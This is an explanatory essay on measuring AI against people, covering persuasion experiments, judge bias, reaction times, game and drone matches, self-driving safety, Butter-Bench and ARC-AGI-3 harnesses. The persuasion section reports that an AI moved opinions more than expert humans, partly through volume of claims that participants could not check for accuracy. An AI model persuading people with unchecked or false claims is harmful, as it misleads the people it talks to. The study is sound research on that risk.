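Both results can be right, but neither supports a claim about professional work in general. GDPval is more relevant to a firm that mainly writes reports, and the Remote Labor Index to an animation studio. Because the tasks in such tests are so self-contained, Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would mean professionals delegating more tasks to machines, rather than machines taking over whole jobs.

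### Persuasion: letting the audience decide

A tester can also compare how responses affect the people who receive them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured changes in participants' opinions rather than asking anyone to pick the better argument. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

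A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions, in points relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved opinions than those humans did. The AI's lead in the last row comes from a second study.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people from an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
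| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers did a lot to help the humans. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second study, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier chats. This coaching may have helped a little, but the one-point improvement could easily be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

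The AI had one obvious advantage. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as much as the debaters and wait as long, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). This is evidence of parity because the interval is narrow and centred on zero.

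The unrestricted result is the relevant one for elections, because a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down. The restricted result is relevant to argument quality, and suggests that the AI argues no better per word than a good debater but gets more words and facts into the conversation.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of nearly 15 pence is much more certain.

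Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the chats. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. On a new donation decision, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

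The experiments covered only text chats between strangers, and the participants had signed up for paid studies. A canvasser at the front door might be more persuasive, and a friend or family doctor might be even more so.

### How judges go wrong

All of these results depend on how good the judges are. In the persuasion experiments, the number of factual claims in a chat was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims were wrong. A persuader can therefore give the "better" response, judged by its effect on people's views, while making more false claims.

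A preference for long answers can look just like superiority. Suppose a machine and a person give equally good answers, but judges simply pick the longer one in 20% of comparisons, and the machine always writes more. It wins all of those and half of the rest:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

Running more comparisons would only narrow the interval around 60% and make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion. A length limit removes the bias, but it can also remove a real advantage, since a longer report is sometimes more useful.

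Style is also hard to separate from quality. In the first round of GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude had the higher score overall. Clients care about layout, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong. But a tester who mainly wants to know whose figures are correct should have judges score accuracy separately. Brand and Burnham note that we don't know much about how the judges in either test of professional work were steered away from superficial features.

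Judges can sometimes recognise a machine's answer even when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the writing. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself. If 30% of judges recognise the machine's work and always vote against it, a machine that would win 60% of truly blind comparisons wins only 42% (0.7 × 0.6). Judges who are impressed by AI would bias the result the other way.

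Testers could ask judges afterwards which answer they thought was the machine's, which would show how often they recognise it. Hackenburg and colleagues decided against asking because most participants had several chats, and the question might have affected the later ones. Testers could also have someone rewrite all the answers in the same style, but that changes what the judges are supposed to assess.

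Even unbiased judges make mistakes. Two GDPval experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each expert independently picks the truly better work with probability j, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

j² + (1 − j)² = 0.71

This gives j ≈ 0.82. A machine that was better every time would then have a measured win rate of only 82%, below the 95% threshold for superintelligence in the Strong Turing Test. A majority vote of three such judges would raise its win rate to about 92%, and five judges to about 96%. The problem is less severe in practice, because experts probably disagree most when the two pieces of work are close in quality. But anyone who sets a 95% threshold should first check that the judges are reliable enough for a machine to reach it.

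Judges also miss flaws if they don't look closely. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes on a submission in the first round. One project in the index required realistic images of a redesigned bathroom and a floor plan. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, not from the crude 3D model in the same submission. The Center for AI Safety points out that a judge has to open the 3D file to catch this.

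### Answers too advanced to assess

More time doesn't help a judge who can't understand the answers. If judges can follow the answers in only 40% of comparisons and guess on the rest, a machine that is always better will win 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of them. A much better machine would also win 70%, so the results wouldn't show which machine is better. Judges might also do worse than chance, because an expert may well choose a wrong answer that agrees with the textbook over a correct one that contradicts it.

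This hasn't been a serious problem for price quotes and logos, but it would be for a machine that does original research beyond what the judges know. A test for superintelligence is meant to find such machines.

One solution is to set tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. In mathematics, a machine can write its proof in a formal language and a simple program can then verify every step, so the judge doesn't have to understand the proof.

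Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem is useless. The program also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting or which of two valid proofs explains more. Most importantly, hardly anything outside mathematics and computing has a proof, and nobody can prove, for example, that a marketing plan is the best one available.

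For many other questions, such as the diagnoses of the emergency patients in Boston, a tester can wait to find out the right answer. Forecasts are even easier to score. If a machine repeatedly predicts events better than the experts do, the experts can see that it was right without following its reasoning.

But outcomes are noisy, so comparing them often takes many cases. Suppose 80% of patients recover when doctors choose the treatment and 84% when a machine does. A trial would need about 1,440 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Some outcomes take decades to arrive, and it would be unethical to test a machine's advice on patients without good reason to think it safe. An outcome can also be the wrong one to measure. The persuasion experiment measured real donations, which don't show that what the AI told people was true.

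José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence, has proposed replacing the human judges with machines. In principle, the test would then no longer be limited by human understanding. Using machines would also be much cheaper than paying experts for an hour per comparison.

The evidence so far suggests caution about automated graders. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. But a grader with high average agreement can still err consistently in one direction. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted its strictness until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where humans accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models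 in nearly the right order.

An automated judge like this is useful for tracking which model is ahead, but not for deciding whether a model has caught up with people. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because inspecting the work takes the same computer skills, such as operating 3D software, that the models lack when they produce it.

Better models may overcome this weakness, but testers would still need to know when to trust a machine judge. They can't compare it with human judges on answers that no human can assess. They could instead test it on cases where only they have the correct answer, such as proofs with a deliberate error or forecasts about events that happened after its training ended. Failing these tests would show that the judge is unreliable, but a judge that passes may still fail on harder material, particularly if it tends to make the same mistakes as the machine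 it is grading.

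## Measuring speed of response

A tester needs only a clock to measure speed, which avoids the problems with using judges. Interpreting a fast response is harder. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's quick replies were probably part of its advantage over the debaters. In other tests, a fast response may only show that the respondent guessed or had better equipment.

### How quickly people react

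In a simple reaction, a person makes the same response to every signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 volunteers from Rotorua in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The volunteers took 231 milliseconds (ms) on average, or 213 ms after subtracting the delay of about 18 ms from the monitor and mouse.

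In a choice reaction, the person also has to decide which response to make. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction time task* (2015), the same team, Woods, Wyma and colleagues, had largely the same volunteers press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. Responses took 550 ms on average, and 93.5% were correct. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, averaged 472 ms and the oldest, aged 59 to 65, averaged 590 ms. A machine that took 530 ms would be slower than the average volunteer in their twenties and faster than the average volunteer in their fifties.

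Reaction time also depends on the number of alternatives. The Hick–Hyman law says that

RT = a + b log₂ N

Here RT is the mean reaction time and N is the number of equally likely alternatives. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* explains that the constant a covers the parts of the reaction time that don't depend on N, such as seeing the signal and moving the finger. Each doubling of N adds b to RT.

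Sleimen-Malkoun, Temprado and Berton (2013), in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, measured both constants with a semicircle of up to 16 buttons. For ten young adults, a was 316.7 ms and b was 76.9 ms. With eight buttons, the law predicts

316.7 + 76.9 × log₂ 8 = 316.7 + 76.9 × 3 ≈ 547 ms

The young adults actually took 569 ms. The same calculation gives 801 ms for 14 people with an average age of 78, who took 808 ms.

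These values apply only to this task, in which participants had to press the button opposite the one that lit up. In a pilot experiment with six other young people, each doubling added 68 ms under this rule but only 31 ms when they pressed the lit button itself.

Practice also affects speed of response. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of alternatives did not affect how fast well-trained people responded. If a tester compares a machine that has practised a task millions of times with volunteers who have had 20 practice trials, some of the machine's lead may come from practice.

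### Fast but wrong

A light sensor wired to a switch reacts to a flash much faster than any person, but it is not intelligent. Even on harder tasks, a respondent can be faster by accepting more mistakes, because more accurate responses need more information, which takes longer to collect. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reports that this trade-off occurs in insects, rodents and primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy data* concludes that neither speed nor accuracy is a direct measure of ability.

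Suppose a machine and a person sort parts on a production line. The machine takes 0.2 seconds per part and gets 80% right, while the person takes 0.5 seconds and gets 95% right. In a minute, the machine sorts 240 parts correctly and 60 incorrectly, and the person sorts 114 correctly and six incorrectly. If each correct part earns one point and each mistake costs c points, the scores are

machine: 240 − 60c

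person: 114 − 6c

The machine scores higher than the person if the penalty for a mistake, c, is below 2.33 points, and lower if it is above. The factory can set c by working out what a mistake costs, but a test of general ability has no natural value for c.

The scores also don't show who is better at recognising a faulty part. If the machine would get 97% right given 0.5 seconds, it is the better inspector and was working too fast. If it would still get only 80%, the person is better. The tester can find out by giving both the same deadline, then repeating the test with shorter and longer deadlines.

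The New Zealand volunteers showed the same trade-off. Those who more often pressed the button too early had shorter average reaction times and missed more signals. Woods and colleagues counted any response within 110 ms of the signal as a false alarm, which is sensible for people, because anyone who responds that fast is almost certainly guessing. But a machine that reliably reacted in 40 ms would have every response counted as a false alarm.

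### Where the time goes

The delay between a stimulus and a response has several parts:

latency = sensing + computing + network + movement

Suppose a robot's camera takes 30 ms to deliver an image, the connection to a distant computer takes 150 ms, the computer takes 100 ms to choose an action and the arm takes 200 ms to move. The total is 480 ms, which is faster than the 550 ms average for people in a choice task. If the connection slows to 300 ms, the total rises to 630 ms and the robot is slower than that average, even though it chooses actions as well as before.

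Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties partly for this reason. They still consider processing speed at least partly cognitive, since a system can solve a problem sooner by using a better strategy or quickly connecting the problem to something it knows. Computing time is the most relevant part of the total when testing how well a machine thinks, but only the total matters when testing whether a car will brake in time.

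Researchers have mistaken equipment delays for human slowness. In the late 19th century, Francis Galton measured simple reaction times of 181 to 189 ms. Large modern studies found averages from 233 to nearly 400 ms, and some researchers concluded that people had become slower and probably less intelligent since Victorian times. Woods and colleagues point out that computer equipment can add as much as 100 ms to the measured time. After they corrected for their own equipment's delays, their youngest volunteers averaged 200 ms, not far from Galton's figures.

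Touchscreens can cause even larger errors. *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing* describes a mechanical device built to respond 105 ms after a signal. When it responded by touching a screen, the test recorded about 499 ms. A tester who compared people using that touchscreen with a machine connected directly to the computer would overstate the machine's advantage by nearly 400 ms.

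People's movements take time too. Woods and colleagues used a finger-tapping test to estimate how long a button press takes, then subtracted that from each volunteer's reaction time. That left 131 ms for detecting the signal. Detection time hardly changed with age, so the older volunteers were slower mainly because of their movements. A program that sends its moves directly to a game has no such delay, which is one reason developers have slowed their programs down in matches against people.

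### Video games and imposed delays

DeepMind announced in January 2019 that AlphaStar, its program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, had won all ten games against two professional players. AlphaStar could observe every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. In a live rematch, a version that had to use the camera lost to one of the same players. That version had also had less training, so the loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

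*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes a later version of DeepMind's program that played under stricter limits. It used the camera view, its actions took effect after a delay, and it could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It still ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. Better choices must explain much of this result, although the limit allowed short bursts of very fast play, and the program made every action with perfect precision.

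OpenAI Five, a team of five programs, beat the Dota 2 world champions two games to none in April 2019. Restrictions on the game included a choice of only 17 of its more than a hundred heroes. The programs received the state of the game as data instead of screen images, so they had every visible health score immediately. OpenAI had earlier raised the programs' reaction time from 80 to 200 ms and reported no obvious change in how they played. OpenAI attributed their strength more to teamwork than to reflexes.

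Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy provides the clearest evidence on reflexes. Sophy drives in a realistic racing game and knows the exact position and speed of every car nearby, which a person has to judge by eye. In July 2021 it beat leading human drivers in time trials but lost the team race 86–70. After more training, it won a rematch 104–52 in October. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, put its normal reaction time at under 30 ms. They retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms on one track, and it still lapped faster than any human at every delay. So Sophy doesn't need faster reactions to drive a faster lap, but the experiment didn't cover races against other cars, where surprises are more common.

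All three companies tested their own systems. The matches were public or involved well-known players, though, so the results themselves aren't in much doubt.

### Drone racing

Drone racing makes it easier to give a person and a machine similar information. In first-person-view (FPV) racing, the pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers with two joysticks. A machine can use a camera on its own drone.

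Swift, an autonomous drone system from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions in 2022. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that it won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest lap. With so few races, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%. Swift had a motion sensor that measured the drone's acceleration directly, while the pilots had to judge it from the video, but its camera delivered fewer images per second than theirs.

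Swift needed about 40 ms to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 ms for the pilots. It took off about 120 ms earlier on average and flew some turns more tightly, so faster reactions and better routes both contributed to its wins. Of the ten races it lost, eight ended in a collision with a gate or the other drone.

Swift raced on a track its developers controlled. *On Your Own* (2025) shows how much the setting can affect the result. Its drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena fitted with measuring equipment, but was only "competitive" with a champion in an arena without it. The drone had a stereo camera, which can judge distance by comparing two views. The *On Your Own* team planned to replace it with a single camera, closer to the human pilot's equipment.

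A drone from Delft University of Technology raced with one camera in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. According to *MonoRace* (2026), the team's own account, the track had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and the organisers banned outside equipment for tracking the drones' positions. The Delft drone won both the time trial for machines and the knockout races against people. According to Techno-Science's *At 100 km/h, an autonomous FPV drone beats human champions*, it beat three former world champions using its camera, a motion sensor and a small neural network that adjusted the motors 500 times a second. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* calls it the first machine to beat a human pilot in an international racing competition.

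The organiser's chief executive, Stephane Timpano, gives a simpler explanation in *Human versus machine* (Al Zaabi, 2026), saying the AI won "because the human made a mistake". Both explanations could be true, since a pilot who has to keep up with a very fast drone takes more risks. The Delft drone's obvious weakness was that it couldn't avoid other drones, and it came third in a race between four machines.

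The human won the next time, in January 2026, when the South Korean champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final. TII Racing had set the fastest lap in the machines' speed contest, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* describes how Kim often let the drone take the lead, flew carefully through the gates and waited for it to crash. With the score at 4–4, the drone hit a gate and couldn't recover.

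Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told the newspaper that the difference between Kim and the autonomous drone was that Kim could recover after hitting something and continue. She said the drone was also sensitive to unfamiliar lighting and to turbulence from other aircraft. Kim had to fly through turbulence too, and he found it unnerving to see the other drone ahead of him.

A 5–4 result is weak evidence about who is better, because two equally good opponents would finish a best-of-nine match 5–4, in either direction, about 27% of the time. The final does support the more limited conclusion that the drone could fly very fast and react quickly, and that Kim won by choosing a safer strategy and recovering from mistakes.

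| Machine | Did it see what the person saw? | Limit on its speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, later version | Similar view, delivered as data | Delay and a cap on actions | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five | No, it read the game's data | Delay of about 200 ms | Won 2–0 |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | No, it had exact positions | No added delay in the races | Lost 86–70, then won 104–52 |
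| Swift | Similar view, plus a motion sensor | None | Won 15 of 25 races |
| Delft drone | Similar view, plus a motion sensor | None | Won the knockout races |
| TII Racing drone | Similar view, plus onboard sensors | None | Lost the final 5–4 |

### Table tennis

A table-tennis robot has to move its arm as well as decide, so its response time includes movement. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot that played 29 people it had not played before. It won 45% of the matches, beating every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players but losing to all the advanced ones.

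The robot tracked the ball with cameras mounted around the table, so its view differed from its opponents'. It couldn't serve, so the rules had the person serve every time. Its wins show that it could choose and make decent returns, but its fast cameras weren't enough to prevent losses. It struggled with very fast and very low balls, partly because of system delays and partly because the arm had to avoid hitting the table.

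### Driving and the careful human

A driver's reaction is harder to time than a button press because danger often develops gradually. If a car in the next lane drifts towards yours, no single moment marks the start of the danger. To compare a self-driving car with a person, testers therefore have to decide when the danger began and how a good driver would have responded.

UN Regulation 157, which sets rules for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, uses a model of a "competent and careful" driver as its standard. The car must avoid collisions that such a driver could avoid. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk after the other car has drifted noticeably from the centre of its lane. The driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds later and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, a deceleration of 0.774 g.

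The total of 1.15 seconds before braking is about five times the simple reaction time in the New Zealand study. The driver has to notice something unexpected, judge that it is dangerous and move a foot to the brake.

Suppose your car is closing in on the other one at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). During the 1.15 seconds before braking, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. It shrinks by about another 9.5 metres before the speeds are equal, so the modelled driver needs

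10 × 1.15 + 9.5 = 21 metres

A machine that starts to brake after 0.3 seconds needs only

10 × 0.3 + 9.5 = 12.5 metres

If the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the machine avoids a collision and the modelled driver doesn't. Both simply brake, so the machine doesn't need to choose a better action to get this result. But a good human driver might have noticed slow traffic ahead of the other car and made room before it moved. A model that reacts only to sideways movement doesn't account for this.

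Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, uses a stricter human standard in some of its tests. Its reference driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone, which makes it better than most real drivers over a long enough period.

Engström and colleagues at Waymo explain NIEON's response timing in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*. Drivers expect other road users to behave in certain ways, such as stopping at a red light, and begin to respond as evidence builds up that they were wrong. The surprise comes early and quickly if a car approaches the light much too fast, but late if it slows down and then pulls out. The researchers estimated these response times from recordings of real crashes and near misses, instead of giving every situation the same delay.

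Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2022) then put this driver and Waymo's software into simulations of fatal crashes that had happened in Arizona, in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo estimated that NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software reduced it by 93%. This is some evidence that the software responds better than even an attentive person. But it comes from a small set of crashes, and Waymo built the software, the human model and the simulation.

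Crashes on real roads provide much more data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), also mostly at Waymo, compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Serious crashes are rare, so the interval for the second figure is wide, from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

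The human drivers in this comparison include people who were drunk, tired, speeding or texting. Waymo's cars never do any of these things and have sensors on all sides, which could explain much of the difference even if the cars reacted no faster than a sober person. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, since those drivers are on its roads. The comparison with NIEON is more relevant to whether machines respond better than people at their best, though the evidence from it is weaker.

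An independent group could help by repeating the simulations with a different model of the human driver. Insurance claims are already a partial check on the road data. The insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, although it did the study with Waymo.

### Language models in real time

Conversation also requires quick responses. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) reports that, across ten languages, people typically start to answer a question about 200 ms after it ends. That is as fast as a simple reaction, but choosing and preparing even one word takes around 600 ms. Levinson and Torreira (2015) conclude that people plan their answer while the other person is still speaking and predict when that person will finish.

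Early voice assistants waited for the speaker to finish, turned the speech into text, generated a reply and read it aloud. OpenAI said in May 2024 that this took an average of 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, while GPT-4o, which handles sound directly, took an average of 320 ms. By OpenAI's own measurements, the delay had fallen from about 27 times the human delay to less than twice the human delay.

A shorter gap before a reply isn't always better. A machine that always answers within 100 ms will sometimes interrupt a person who has only paused to think. An instant refusal can also seem rude, because people often wait longer before they refuse a request. A test of spoken conversation therefore has to count interruptions and judge the answers as well as measure the delay. It should also use a normal internet connection, because that is how people use these systems.

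Video games can test whether language models keep up with events. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play games from the 1990s using only the picture on the screen. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the main set of games in real time. In an easier version that paused the game while the model was thinking, it completed 1.6%. The delay lowered the score, but the models played badly even with unlimited time to think, so faster hardware alone wouldn't have helped much. These scores don't show how the much stronger models released since then would do.

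### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) from the company Andon Labs gave people and language models the same robot to control, a small wheeled machine with a camera and a map. Its main job was to fetch butter in an office. The researchers chose a robot without arms so that skill with a gripper wouldn't affect the result. Three people operated it through a web page with the same tools as the models, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

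The six tasks included finding some packages, working out which one contained the butter, and delivering it within 15 minutes. Each model tried each task five times. The people completed 95% of the tasks on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Identify the butter | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
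| Notice that the recipient has moved | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until someone takes the butter | 67 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan a route in short steps | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Do the whole delivery | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The models were faster than the people on every task. Sharrock and colleagues say they expected this because they had designed the controls to be easy for language models. They also measured time only on successful attempts. If a model fails whenever a task takes long, its slow attempts are left out of the average and it looks faster than it is.

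Sometimes the robot failed because it acted too quickly. In the waiting task, it had to stay until the person confirmed that they had taken the butter. Grok 4 announced that it had arrived and drove back to its charger within six seconds. Across all six models, only three of 30 attempts succeeded. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.1 told the person it would wait and stayed until they confirmed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were arguably superior on the first task, since they found the packages every time, as the people did, and took less time. With five attempts each, though, a model with a true success rate of only 55% would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. The web page is a bigger problem, because a person who has to type each distance and angle spends time on the controls that a model doesn't. A fairer test would give the human operators a joystick and live video.

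## Long tasks, tools and working conditions

In Butter-Bench, a robot could find the right package and still fail by driving away before anyone had taken the butter. Many useful tasks also require a chain of actions, and one bad action can spoil the result.

Small error rates compound over many steps. If a machine gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If it corrects half of its mistakes, this rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Long tasks therefore test both whether a machine can avoid mistakes and whether it can recover from them.

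A person answering a single question relies mostly on what they already know, but their result on a day-long task also depends on what they remember from the morning, which tools they have, how much they can spend and when they have to stop. For a machine, most of this depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, so the score measures the model and the harness together.

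Before a run, the tester should fix these conditions for both the people and the machine:

- what they know at the start, including instructions and practice
- what they can remember or write down between actions
- which tools, websites and outside help they may use
- how long they have, and whether waiting for a computer counts
- how much money or computing they may spend
- how many attempts they get, and which one counts
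- what counts as cheating, and how to score a run that contains it
- when the tester may step in, for example after a crash

Identical limits can still have unequal effects. A 24-hour deadline gives a machine 24 working hours and a person perhaps ten.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2, consists of 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The games are turn-based, so reaction time doesn't matter.

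The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. People had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. It paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they completed. It left out the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

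ARC Prize kept a game in ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two out of ten people completed all of it, the same two-person minimum as in ARC-AGI-2. It bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the 25 public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one of these games completed it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

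The score depends on how many actions the machine needs. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle person's number, h, as the human baseline. A machine that completes the level in a actions scores

S = (h / a)²

Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A machine that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on that level, which can make up for a slow level elsewhere in the game. A level it doesn't complete scores zero.

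Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has weight 1 and the last has weight 5. A machine that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the fifth scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 66.7%

The total score is the average over all games, so very different performances can produce the same total. A machine would score 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on 63% of the games and scored zero on the rest.

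The baseline comes only from people who completed the level, so the typical player scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best of ten human players. ARC Prize switched to the middle player in April, partly because one person's lucky choice could set the standard. Under the new rule, the best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

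In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. ARC Prize put the new baseline's effect at about half a percentage point, so it explains almost none of this rise. Once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected even machines that could solve the games to need many more actions than people.

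### Why Astra got two scores on the same day

The same day, Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember.

OpenAI had examined this problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to choose each new move without the reasoning behind the earlier ones.

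OpenAI then let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. These two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced the text it produced to a sixth. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, gives a model this kind of memory.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes it chooses to write | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed |
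| Who designed the memory | ARC Prize, in the same way for every model | The model's developer |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Astra's score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every model the same minimal memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

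The Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer harness for comparing Astra with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. In a run with this harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that Astra, when it has a working memory, can learn short, unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as the people who complete them.

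The score leaves out everything that happens between actions, including the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game across 55 semi-private games. That is roughly 27 times the $12.78 or so that ARC Prize paid its human participants per game attempted, before bonuses.

Neither score shows that Astra is an AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. Training on similar games could also have raised the scores. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to limit this advantage, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI trained the model on.

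A harness can also contain solutions that a person worked out. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when it used a harness from Duke University, but stayed at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this as a reason to keep specially built harnesses off the official leaderboard. The objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because its memory features are meant for long conversations in general.

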